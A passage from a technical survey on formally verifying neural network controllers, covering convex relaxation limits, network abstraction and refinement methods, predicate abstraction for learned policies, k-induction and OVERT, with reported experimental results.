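Verification might still be decidable for ordinary controllers with only sigmoid and tanh activations, even if arithmetic with exponentials is not. This is because the second direction of the theorem depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues had not found a way to do without it. An earlier result shows that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids, although Wu and colleagues call the algorithm computationally prohibitive. If a small error in the output is acceptable, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks without any error.

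This last result suggests that the obstacle to termination is a property with no margin. Suppose the inputs are bounded and the true output always stays below its limit by at least some fixed amount. Any spurious violation must then give at least one neuron a value whose error exceeds a certain minimum. A lemma at p also corrects the values near p, as long as its segments are not too steep, so the next error of that size must be at least some fixed distance away. Only finitely many such points fit into a bounded interval, so refinement ends if each round corrects every neuron with a wrong value. In a closed loop, this guarantees termination only for single-step queries, and the search for an invariant can still go on forever.

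Without a margin, the method can fail even on a tiny network. The sum ρ(x) + ρ(−x), where ρ is the sigmoid, is 1 for every x, so it never exceeds 1. But linear lemmas about each neuron separately can match the two curves only at finitely many points. At every other x, they allow both outputs to be slightly too high, so the sum can exceed 1, and the solver can keep finding such points forever. The equation ρ(−x) = 1 − ρ(x), which relates the two neurons, proves the claim at once.

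## Can refinement treat groups of neurons instead of one neuron at a time?

The equation ρ(−x) = 1 − ρ(x) succeeds where lemmas about single neurons fail because it relates two neurons to each other. ReLU has a similar equation:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

In the running example this gives r₁ − r₂ = x, which turns x' = 3x − 2.5r₁ + 2.5r₂ into x' = 3x − 2.5x = 0.5x. That proves the property without a case split. It also proves the stronger claim x' ≤ 0.5x, which otherwise needs a split at exactly 0. The equation r₁ − r₂ = x is true for every x, so it can go into T without a guard.

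### What separate bounds lose

No set of unconditional bounds on individual neurons implies this equation. The spurious point found earlier, x = 0, r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0.5, satisfies all such bounds but violates the equation, since r₁ − r₂ is −0.5 there.

Bounding the two neurons together removes the point. As x goes from −1 to 1, the triple (x, r₁, r₂) moves along a straight segment from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0), then along another to (1, 1, 0). The smallest convex region containing both segments is a triangle in the plane r₁ − r₂ = x. At x = 0, the separate bounds allow any r₁ and r₂ from 0 to 0.5, while the triangle allows only those values where r₁ = r₂.

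This suggests a way to refine groups of neurons. If a spurious candidate lies outside the joint region of some neurons, a linear inequality about those neurons excludes it without adding a case for the solver. Only a condition can exclude a candidate inside the region, such as x = 0, r₁ = r₂ = 0.5. The two errors at this point cancel in the running example, but they add up in the network from the Reluplex example, which sums the two neurons to compute |x|. At x = 0, both the separate bounds and the joint region allow that network an output of 1 instead of 0, so grouping does not help there.

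Trained networks seldom contain exact opposites like x and −x, but a close match still gives a useful lemma. If the second neuron's input is −x + e, the equation is off by at most |e|, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied verifiers that treat neurons separately, replacing each activation with a convex region and then bounding the output of the resulting network. They proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, no such verifier can give tighter bounds than one that uses the smallest convex region around each activation. For ReLU, that region is the triangle relaxation. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

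To measure how much the barrier matters, they computed the best possible bounds on ReLU image classifiers by solving linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron. In each test, they checked whether small changes to an image's pixels could make the classifier give a wrong answer. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

One of the networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on deliberately altered images. An attack produced wrong answers on 15.9% of the test images. The best relaxation that treats each neuron separately left 61.6% of the images unproved, and a much faster approximate method left 71.3%. An exact solver, given an hour per image, showed that at most 34.4% are vulnerable. So at least 27% of the images are safe, but no relaxation of separate neurons can prove them safe without splitting.

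Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest pixel change that each method could prove harmless, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or attack-based training, this change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change the attack found, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These ratios may overstate the looseness, since the true limit lies between the two changes.

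The gap depends heavily on training. For a network of the same size trained with such a relaxation, the best relaxation left 17.2% unproved, compared with an exact figure of 14.5%. This is encouraging for controllers, because their designers can often choose how to train them.

### Bounds on several inputs or several neurons

Bounds on a single neuron can be tighter than the triangle if they use its inputs individually instead of their weighted sum. For example, Bollig's network computes the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. If both lie between 0 and 1, its only undecided neuron is r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is r + x₂. The triangle gives r ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which allows an output of 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But r ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds for all these inputs, and it limits the output to 1, the true maximum.

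*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a verifier on inequalities of this kind. Its fast version proved more than any method limited to triangles could. These inequalities add nothing in the running example, because x is each neuron's only input.

Multi-neuron relaxations, such as PRIMA, bound several neurons of a layer jointly, as in the flat triangle above. The groups must be small because k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ phase patterns, and the joint region has to cover them all.

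Such bounds would not be exact even if groups could be any size. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, analyze an ideal relaxation that uses the smallest convex region for a whole layer. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all of these pairs. But a convex region that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0.

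Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. The same is true for relaxations that treat any fixed number of layers together, and for networks with sigmoid or tanh. They overcome this limit either by adding specially designed ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged or by splitting the input region. With splitting, joint bounds need fewer parts than separate bounds. Group lemmas can therefore reduce the number of case splits, but in general they can't replace splitting.

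How tight the bounds are depends on the network as well as the function it computes. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that for every piecewise-linear function of one variable, there is a network with a single layer of ReLUs that computes it and that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly. If the function is convex, the triangle relaxation alone can achieve exact bounds. A trained network may compute the same function in a form that gives looser bounds. The controller in the running example computes −2.5x. When x is between −1 and 1, the network 2.5 − 2.5 ReLU(x + 1) computes the same function, and it needs no relaxation because its only neuron is always active.

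### Why one correction removes less in a larger network

In a wide network, many neurons contribute to the output. Suppose we replace each of the two neurons in the running example with 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original weight. The function is the same, and at x = 0 the relaxation still allows a next state of 1.25. But making one copy of ReLU(−x) exact now lowers that value by only 0.0125. The procedure must correct 20 copies to bring it down to 1, and another 20 copies of ReLU(x) for the lower limit. It can correct them all in one round, but every later query then contains the lemmas for all of them.

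Adding layers makes the error worse, because each layer's error widens the range of inputs to the next. Salman and colleagues list this among the causes of the barrier. For example, suppose the controller passes x through several layers before multiplying it by −2.5, and each layer reproduces its input z as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). At x = 0, every layer should return 0. With a separate triangle for each ReLU, however, the first layer can return anything between −0.5 and 0.5, the second anything between −0.75 and 0.75, and layer k anything between −(1 − 2⁻ᵏ) and 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

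With five layers, the next state from x = 0 can reach 2.42. Making one layer exact lowers this only to 2.34, and the violation remains until all five are exact, because a single relaxed layer still allows a next state of 1.25. The joint equation removes a layer's entire error without a case split, but each layer needs its own copy. Errors build up over time steps in much the same way.

### Merging neurons

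The 100 identical copies suggest another approach, shrinking the network before verifying it. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) does this in a CEGAR loop. The abstraction is a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the property is that the output never exceeds some number c, a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

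The first step sorts the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. Raising a neuron's value may push the output up through one connection and down through another, so the method splits each neuron into as many as four copies. It gives every copy the original incoming weights and divides the outgoing connections among the copies. Each copy then has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value can move the output in only one direction. The network still computes the same function but may have four times as many neurons.

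The method can then merge any two neurons of the same layer and class:

- The outgoing weights of the merged neuron are the sums of the two neurons' outgoing weights.
- If the neurons raise the output, each incoming weight is the larger of the two original weights.
- If they lower the output, each incoming weight is the smaller of the two.

In an example from the paper, three neurons that raise the output have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and the merged neuron has weights (4, −1). For the input (1, 0), the three neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron replaces them all with 4.

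If the smaller network violates the property but the original does not on the same input, refinement splits a neuron off from a merged one. It chooses the neuron based on how far its value and incoming weights differ from those of the merged neuron. For the input (1, 0), the first neuron's value is off by 3 and its largest weight difference is also 3, which gives a score of 9. The other two neurons score 0 and 4, so refinement splits off the first. Refinement always ends, because in the worst case it undoes every merge.

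Merging removes duplication. The 100 copies of ReLU(−x) have identical incoming weights, so they merge into one neuron with exactly the same effect, and one correction then achieves what previously took 20. Merging can't exploit cancellation, though, because only neurons in the same class can merge, and ReLU(x) lowers the control input while ReLU(−x) raises it, which puts them in different classes.

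Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, improve the method by sorting neurons into only two classes, those that raise the output and those that lower it. The first step therefore at most doubles the network. They also add a second operation, freezing, which replaces a neuron with a constant, either its upper bound if it raises the output or its lower bound if it lowers it. In their example, the original network returns 5 for a certain input. Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

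At each step, the NARv tool picks the operation with the smaller estimated loss. Refinement is harder than in the earlier method because the result depends on the order of the operations. Undoing them in an arbitrary order could produce a network that is no longer an abstraction. NARv therefore records the dependencies between operations and undoes an operation only when no remaining operation depends on it.

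Liu and colleagues tested NARv on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using Marabou to verify the abstract networks. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, NARv solved all 25 problems, three more than Marabou alone, and cut the average time by 86.3%, from 7,085 seconds to 972. For changes of up to 0.05, NARv solved 20 problems and Marabou alone solved 7. On the easiest problems, with changes of up to 0.02, abstraction raised the average time from 60 seconds to 100.

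Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the method of Elboher and colleagues on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. For the smallest input changes, NARv took 50 seconds on average, while two versions of the earlier method took 629 and 1,373. For the largest changes, NARv solved 886 of 900 problems, while the two versions of the earlier method solved 327 and 233.

### How much of the network comes back

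Abstraction helps only if a proof succeeds before refinement has rebuilt the original network. The next table gives the size of the final abstract network on ACAS Xu, averaged over the problems each method solved. In robustness problems, the task is to determine whether small input changes can alter the advice. Sizes in the first two rows include the networks' ten inputs and outputs, while sizes in the other rows include only hidden neurons.

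| Method and problems | Original size | Final size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, 90 safety properties | 310 | 385 | 58 |
| Elboher and colleagues, 900 robustness problems | 310 | 104 | 805 |
| The same method as run by Liu and colleagues, changes up to 0.04 | 300 | 684 | 233 |
| NARv, changes up to 0.01 | 300 | 271 | 888 |
| NARv, changes up to 0.02 | 300 | 210 | 881 |
| NARv, changes up to 0.04 | 300 | 229 | 886 |

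NARv's final networks kept 70% to 90% of the original number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues' networks often ended up larger than the originals because the first step had quadrupled their size. A larger network can still be easier to verify. Marabou alone solved only 35 of the 90 safety properties, and on the problems that both approaches solved, abstraction cut the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

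The one large reduction, to 104 neurons, came on problems where Elboher and colleagues had chosen inputs for which the network's preferred advice scored far better than the runner-up. Abstraction cut the median time on these problems from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, but it solved only 805 of the 900, while Marabou alone solved 893.

Refinement goes furthest when the property is actually violated. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, abstract image classifiers by cutting a layer's neurons off from their inputs, letting each cut neuron take any value within its bounds, and removing everything that fed only into cut neurons. When the property held, the proof usually succeeded on a small network. When it didn't, refinement often restored the whole original network. They conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective.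 Incremental linearization also needs more refinement for violations than for proofs.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to avoid refinement by adjusting the property as well as the network. In their example, the original network's output is at most 714, and the property is that it never exceeds 800. Merging the network's two hidden neurons produces outputs between 1,400 and 1,470, so the proof fails, and refinement would restore the original network. But merging has added at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 to every output. They therefore raise the limit by 686, to 1,486, and the merged network satisfies it.

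But this adjustment can't prove anything new. The bound of 714 already proved that the original network's output stays below 800. In general, let U be the upper bound on the original network's output, L the lower bound on the merged network's output, and c the limit. The adjusted limit is c + L − U. Since the merged network's output is always at least L, it can stay within the adjusted limit only if U ≤ c, and in that case U alone proves the property.

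Cohen and colleagues completed 2,674 problems with the adjustment and 1,618 without it. By this argument, a bound on the original network would have given the additional proofs directly. Their ACAS Xu results fit this explanation. With the crudest way of computing bounds, the adjusted and unadjusted methods each completed 397 problems. With a tighter way, the adjusted method completed 851.

### Replacing neurons with linear combinations of others

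Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, look for redundancy in neurons' outputs instead of in their weights. They run the network on a set of sample inputs and record every neuron's output. In each layer they keep the neurons whose outputs vary most and approximate every other neuron by a weighted sum of the kept ones, using least squares to find the coefficients. They then delete each approximated neuron and add its contribution to the outgoing weights of the kept neurons.

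In MNIST classifiers with four layers of at least 400 neurons, Chau and colleagues deleted 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. A method that merges neurons with similar incoming weights removed only 55%. Refinement restores deleted neurons when the smaller network labels an image differently from the original. With their most thorough rule for choosing which neurons to restore, one or two were typically enough to correct an image.

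Accuracy on images is not a proof, though, and the formal guarantee is much weaker. Suppose that, for all inputs in some set, every deleted neuron differs from its replacement by at most ε. For a network with L layers, counting input and output, the two networks' outputs then differ by at most

b(aᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/(a − 1)

For ReLU, b is ε times the size of the largest weight matrix, and a is that size plus a term for the added weights. If the matrices have size 3, the added term is negligible and ε is 0.01, the error of a six-layer network is guaranteed to be at most 3.63, or 363 times ε. Chau and colleagues call their bound "still not very practical", although the errors they measured were far smaller than the bound.

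A bigger problem for safety proofs is that ε must hold for every input in the set, but the method measures it only on samples. If all the samples in the running example have x ≥ 0, the neuron ReLU(−x) outputs 0 on every sample, so the method can delete it with no measured error. The remaining controller then applies no control when x is negative. From x = −1, the smaller system moves to −3, while the real system moves to −0.5.

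### What a controller needs

The experiments in these papers all test single passes through a network, and most use classifiers. A merged network bounds one output in one direction, which is enough for a property like "the output never exceeds c". Chau and colleagues point out that any other property must first be built into the network, and that the resulting abstraction can't be used for other properties.

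A plant needs both upper and lower bounds on its control input. In the running example, u must be neither too high nor too low to keep x between −1 and 1. If the plant is linear, one can add it to the network and verify 3x + u ≤ 1 and −3x − u ≤ 1 as separate properties, each with its own merged network. This works for a fixed candidate invariant, but IC3 generates new inequalities throughout its search, and each would need another merged network.

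Alternatively, one can build two merged networks for each control output, one for an upper bound and one for a lower bound, and put both bounds into T. This is sound and works for every query, but it loses the relations between outputs. For example, two control signals that always add up to zero could vary independently in T.

The bounds on u also have to be tight, because the controller works by cancelling the plant's own motion. At x = 1, the plant alone would move the state to 3, and the control input u = −2.5 brings it back to 0.5. An upper bound on u may therefore exceed the true value by at most 0.5 there. Freezing the neuron ReLU(x) at its lower bound of 0 raises the bound on u from −2.5 to 0, which allows a next state of 3, so refinement has to restore the neuron.

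The incoming values must also be nonnegative, because otherwise choosing the larger incoming weight can give a smaller value. Values from a ReLU layer are never negative, but a controller's inputs often are. For example, merging the two neurons of |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives 2 ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −1, below the true value of 1. Measuring x from the lower end of its range, here −1, fixes this. The merged network becomes 2x + 4, which is a valid but very loose bound, since it allows 4 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The bound holds only for x ≥ −1, so it needs a guard in T, as do bounds from freezing.

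The cutting method of Ostrovsky and colleagues bounds all outputs from above and below at once. But it relies on the sparse connections of convolutional networks. Most small controllers are fully connected, and Ostrovsky and colleagues expect the method to remove very few neurons from such networks.

Linear combinations also give bounds in both directions, and one could use them as lemmas without deleting any neurons. One could fit an approximate equation between neurons by least squares on sample states, then use a network verifier to bound its error over the whole candidate invariant. This gives a pair of linear inequalities, which can go into T with the candidate invariant as their guard. In the running example, least squares on samples of both signs would find r₁ − r₂ = x, if the combination may include the network's input x. Chau and colleagues combine only neurons of the same layer,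 so their version would not find this equation.

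## What happened when the full loop was tried on neural controllers?

Incremental linearization works well on many loops that contain no neural network, and several kinds of refinement work well on networks alone. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) came closest to testing the two together in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. They encoded learned controllers in the input language of nuXmv, the model checker where Cimatti and colleagues implemented incremental linearization. They then compared nuXmv's algorithms with their own CEGAR tool for neural networks.

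### The comparison with nuXmv

The controllers are policies for planning problems. Each has one output neuron per action and chooses the action with the highest output. An action is possible only in states that satisfy its guard, a linear condition, and it changes the state by linear formulas. All state variables are bounded integers. An action can have several outcomes, and a proof has to cover all of them. For example, moving a block may fail, which raises the recorded cost of moving that block.

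Some problems involve stacking four, six or eight blocks, and a state is bad if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are bad. In the transport problem, a truck has to deliver packages across a bridge with limited capacity. For the blocks and the puzzle, only some policies take the costs of moves into account. There are 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs.

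With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per run, the specialized tool proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. None of the six nuXmv algorithms proved any policy safe, although five of them can in principle. All six ran out of time even on four blocks with the smallest network (32 hidden neurons in total), which took the specialized tool 8.6 seconds. The tool's slowest proof, for an 8-puzzle policy, took 11.7 hours, so some of the undecided policies may have needed more time.

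If a policy chooses an action whose guard is false, the run stops. A policy that gets stuck can therefore count as safe without solving its problem.

nuXmv did better at finding violations. The next table compares the specialized tool with nuXmv's fastest algorithm on each of the six unsafe policies. That algorithm was always a form of bounded model checking.

| Problem and layer size | Specialized tool | Fastest nuXmv algorithm | Steps to the violation |
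|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs, 16 | 281 s | 17 s | 2 |
| 8-puzzle, counting costs, 16 | 8,039 s | 811 s | 4 |
| 8 blocks, counting costs, 16 | 169 s | 8 s | 2 |
| Transport, 16 | 1.3 s | 246 s | 1 |
| Transport, 32 | 64 s | 1,500 s | 1 |
| Transport, 64 | 1.4 s | 16 s | 1 |

IC3 didn't finish on any of the 27 policies. Vinzent and colleagues identify their version of IC3 only by citing a 2012 article by Cimatti and Griggio on software model checking. That article is older than IC3 with implicit predicate abstraction, the version that incremental linearization uses, so it is unclear whether they tested that version. They separately tested nuXmv's implicit predicate abstraction with k-induction instead of IC3, and it found one of the six violations.

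Vinzent and colleagues attribute these failures to the encoding, which has a disjunction for every neuron, and conclude that CEGAR techniques not designed for networks are infeasible here. The results support this for networks encoded exactly in T from the start. But the test did not include the conditional ReLU lemmas described earlier, which would add a neuron's two cases only after a counterexample gives that neuron a wrong value.

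### One copy of the network per abstract step

The specialized tool uses policy predicate abstraction, which was introduced in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022). Like ordinary predicate abstraction, it works with groups of states, called abstract states, and explores them one by one, starting from the initial ones. To decide whether an action can lead from one abstract state to another, it uses a solver to look for a state in the first group where the action's guard is true, the network chooses the action, and the update leads into the second group.

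An example from the 2022 paper has two integers x and y between 0 and 5 and the single condition x ≥ y. One action is possible when x ≥ y and lowers x by 1. From x = y = 1 it leads to x = 0, y = 1, where the condition is false, so without a policy the abstraction must include a step from "true" to "false". If the policy chooses this action only when x > y, then x − 1 is still at least y because both are integers, and the abstraction no longer includes that step.

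Each of the specialized tool's queries concerns one decision, so its formula contains one copy of the network, while bounded model checking needs a copy for every step. For a network with two layers of 64 neurons, a search for violations after four steps involves 512 ReLUs, compared with 128 in each of the tool's queries.

This doesn't explain why IC3 failed, since IC3 also uses one copy per query. The solver may be a better explanation. In the 2022 experiments, policy predicate abstraction was also impractical when a general SMT solver answered every query exactly. Vinzent and colleagues made it practical by trying easier tests first. Some leave out the network or the effect of the action. Another lets the integer variables take real values, so that Marabou can solve the query. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no integer solution either. If it returns a fractional value such as x =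 2.5, the tool tries x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately.

nuXmv relies on a general-purpose solver, so the comparison can't separate a weakness of IC3 from a weakness of the solver that answers its queries. Another difference is the order of the search. The specialized tool first explores the abstract states whose truth values differ least from those of a bad state. Without this rule it solved 13 policies instead of 20, but 8 of the 13 were still safety proofs, which nuXmv never achieved.

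### Violations that the policy would never choose

The 2022 version needed people to supply the conditions. If they supplied too few, each abstract state covered a large region and the queries about the network became hard, while supplying too many made the number of abstract states grow very quickly. The main contribution of the 2023 paper is finding the conditions automatically by CEGAR.

A policy adds a new way for an abstract path to be spurious. The next step may be possible from the state the system has actually reached, but the policy chooses a different action there. The abstraction still contains the step because the policy chooses the required action in another state with the same truth values, which Vinzent and colleagues call the witness.

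To check an abstract path, the tool first ignores the policy and looks for a real run with the same actions. If no such run exists, it refines as in ordinary predicate abstraction. Otherwise, it runs the policy network on each state in the run. If the network always chooses the run's action, the run is a real violation. If not, the tool refines at the first state where the network chooses a different action.

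A small example shows how this refinement works. Let x and y be integers from 0 to 9, starting at x = 3 and y = 6. The action "go" sets both to 0, the only bad state, and the action "wait" changes nothing. The policy chooses "go" if x > y and "wait" otherwise. Since x starts below y, the policy always waits, so the loop is safe.

Suppose the abstraction begins with the conditions x = 0 and y = 0. Both are false in the initial state (3, 6), but they are also false at (7, 2), where the policy goes. The abstraction therefore allows a step into the bad state, with (7, 2) as its witness. Witness splitting adds one condition for each variable that differs between the two states. Since x is smaller in the real state, the first condition is x < 7, and since y is larger, the second is y > 2. Both are true at (3, 6) and false at (7, 2). The refinement could then continue as follows:

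1. The state (6, 3) satisfies both new conditions, and the policy goes there. With this witness, the tool adds x < 6 and y > 3.
2. The state (5, 4) satisfies all the conditions so far, and the policy goes there too. The tool adds x < 5 and y > 4.
3. Every state with the same truth values as (3, 6) now has x ≤ 4 and y ≥ 5. The policy waits in all of them, which completes the proof.

The alternative is to exclude the real state without using the witness. Vinzent and colleagues do this by adding conditions that are all false only at that state. For the state (3, 6) in the example, these are x ≤ 2, x ≥ 4, y ≤ 5 and y ≥ 7. The example has only one initial state, so this finishes in one round, but in general the tool may have to exclude many states one after another. In the experiments, exclusion was faster on 11 policies, mostly easy ones, while witness splitting solved three policies that exclusion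 did not.

If the policy makes its different choice later in the run, a condition on that state alone is not enough, because the abstraction may still fail to distinguish between the states that lead to it. The tool therefore also works out what must be true before each earlier step for the condition to hold. For example, if a step lowers x by 1, x < 7 after the step requires x < 8 before it, so the tool adds x < 8 as a condition too.

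### Why box conditions fit a network poorly

All the conditions in the example compare one variable with a constant, so they divide the states into boxes. The policy's decision boundary is the diagonal x = y. An exact description has to separate (4, 4), where the policy waits, from (5, 4), where it goes, and x < 5 is the only condition of this kind that does so. The same is true all along the diagonal and for both variables, so an exact description needs all 18 dividing lines on the grid, which put each of the 100 states in its own box. The single condition x > y would also separate the states where the policy goes from those where it waits.

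A network's decision boundaries usually slant this way because each neuron combines several inputs. The proof above needed only part of the boundary, so six new conditions were enough. But a proof that depends on a long slanted stretch needs many small boxes, and the number of abstract states grows quickly. Vinzent and colleagues report a limit of about 80 conditions for their tool, with some exceptions, and leave an exact treatment of the boundary to future work.

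The tool still always reaches an answer given enough time and memory, because each refinement separates at least two states that previously had the same truth values, and there are only finitely many states. This argument fails for real numbers, which allow infinitely many states. In the example, the witnesses could then be (7, 2), (6.9, 2.1), (6.89, 2.11) and so on, and the tool would never make the splits that complete the proof. Better conditions can help in particular cases, but no method can guarantee an answer for every loop with infinitely many states, since Schilling and Zimmermann showed that the question is undecidable.

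Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, tried to choose the conditions more carefully. They used Marabou to find which variables affect the policy's choice near the witness and split only on those. They also tried placing the split halfway between the two states instead of at the witness. In the example above, this gives x < 5 and y > 4 at once and finishes the proof in one round instead of three.

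Vinzent and colleagues compared seven strategies on 18 policies, with ten runs each, and found that none was best overall. Splitting halfway was usually slower than splitting at the witness. Restricting the variables mostly shifted work to other refinements. On one six-block policy, it reduced the conditions added by refining the policy's choices from 18 to 10 on average, but the number of rounds rose from 21 to 30 and the total number of conditions stayed at 38. On half of the policies, even random choices gave times of the same order of magnitude as the best strategy. The team suspects that its benchmarks are too small to show a difference. Another possible reason is that all seven strategies still used boxes, so none could follow a slanted boundary.

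### Policies in systems with random outcomes

In these experiments, a proof of safety has to hold even if every risky action turns out badly. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the tool to systems whose outcomes have known probabilities. The property to prove is then that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some limit p. Some choices may still have no probabilities, and the limit has to hold for the worst combination of these choices.

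A single path is usually not enough to violate such a property, so the counterexample is a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than p. This set can be spurious in a new way, because its paths may not share an initial state. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and two paths into bad states each have probability 0.2. Their probabilities add up to 0.4, but if one path starts only from x = 1 and the other only from x = 2, no single initial state leads to a bad state along these paths with probability above 0.2. The tool then splits the initial states, here with the condition x ≤ 1. The policy can cause the same error when each path agrees with its choices but no single initial state allows all the paths.

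Vinzent and colleagues tested the tool on 32 problems adapted from the earlier ones. It searched for lower and upper bounds on the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state, and stopped when the bounds were at most 0.05 apart. It finished on 16 problems within 12 hours. On 10 of those, it found a probability of at least 0.95, so most of the completed analyses identified very unsafe policies instead of proving that a policy is nearly safe. For one four-block policy, it found in about two hours that the probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19.

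The tool had more trouble with policies that may choose only among the possible actions, which is the more realistic setting. It ran out of time or memory on 9 of these 13 problems. The general model checkers for probabilistic systems did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues tried five in various configurations, and only one configuration solved even a single problem. It took 180 seconds, while the specialized tool solved the same problem in less than 80. The states are still bounded integers in this version, and Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work.

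### k-induction for learned policies

k-induction can also prove properties of learned policies for unlimited time, at the cost of k copies of the network. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a tool called whiRL 2.0, which uses Marabou as its solver. It alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, and increases k by one if both fail.

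The main test case is Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten changes of speed, and it has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. One desired property is that Aurora eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent. This can be proved by showing that any k consecutive steps under excellent conditions include an increase in speed, whatever the starting state. The proof succeeded with k = 2 in a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually slows down if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

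The two formulas contain 96 and 240 ReLUs. The number of copies may not be the only reason for the longer time, since the properties also differ, but Amir and colleagues warn that copying the network can make the running time grow exponentially. They limit this growth by using the overlap between inputs. Nine of the ten past observations in one step reappear in the next, shifted by one place, so the copies' inputs are not independent.

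The tool also proved a safety property of Pensieve, a network that selects the resolution of streamed video. If downloads have been slow and little video is left in the buffer, Pensieve should lower the resolution before the download ends. The proof needed only k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. It assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. An earlier version of the tool, limited to bounded model checking, could neither prove nor refute this property.

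Amir and colleagues also describe a partly automatic search for invariants. A user chooses an output property and marks some inputs, and the tool repeatedly halves a range to find the limit at which the property becomes true. For Aurora, it found in a few seconds how much the network can wrongly reduce its speed in excellent conditions. These results hold for a single pass through the network, so they are not inductive invariants.

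The tool's abstraction is also partly manual, since the user specifies which inputs to ignore. For DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster, Amir and colleagues ignored the inputs that describe the resources in use. They proved in seconds that whenever all jobs in the queue are identical, the network prefers starting the second job to waiting, even if no resources are free. If such an abstraction produces a spurious counterexample, the tool returns to the full problem instead of gradually restoring the ignored inputs.

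### OVERT and nonlinear plants

The nuXmv comparison doesn't test the central part of incremental linearization. Its plants are linear apart from the guards, so T contains no products and tangent lemmas aren't needed. For nonlinear plants, the closest work is *OVERT* (2021) by Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, including Ahmed Irfan, whose thesis on incremental linearization was mentioned earlier. *OVERT* argues that the tool of Cimatti and colleagues would not suit neural networks because it would split every ReLU into two cases at the start, making the running time intractable, but reports no experiment with the tool.

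OVERT replaces the plant's nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear bounds and keeps the ReLU network exact. It first breaks each equation into functions of one variable. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes a square, a logarithm and a sine, connected by additions and subtractions. OVERT also has to rewrite products, which incremental linearization does not. To rewrite xy, it shifts both variables into a positive range, where their product equals exp(log x + log y).

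The bounds themselves are tangents and secants, as before. The difference is that OVERT places them in advance so that the area between the bound and the curve is as small as possible. For an upper bound on a convex function f, the best points xᵢ between the secants satisfy

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

For x², this means each point lies halfway between its neighbors. Over the interval from 0 to 2, two secants meet at x = 1, and the bound is x on the first half and 3x − 2 on the second. The bound's largest error is 0.25, compared with 1 for a single secant.

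These bounds are valid only on a limited interval, so OVERT needs a box that contains the state at each time step. It computes the boxes one step at a time, builds new bounds for each, and joins all the steps into one formula. The formula keeps the exact relations between successive states, which the boxes alone would lose. Gurobi then searches the formula for a violation. A violation may be spurious, and OVERT has no refinement loop to remove it, so the user can only ask for more linear pieces and run OVERT again.

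Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with two other tools, allowing 12 hours per problem. The first problem is an inverted pendulum whose controller has two hidden layers of 25 neurons. The pendulum's angle must not fall below −0.2167 radians during 25 steps. OVERT proved this in 77 seconds. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, did not finish within the time limit. NNV, which computes sets of reachable states, finished in 483 seconds, but its sets were too large to prove the property.

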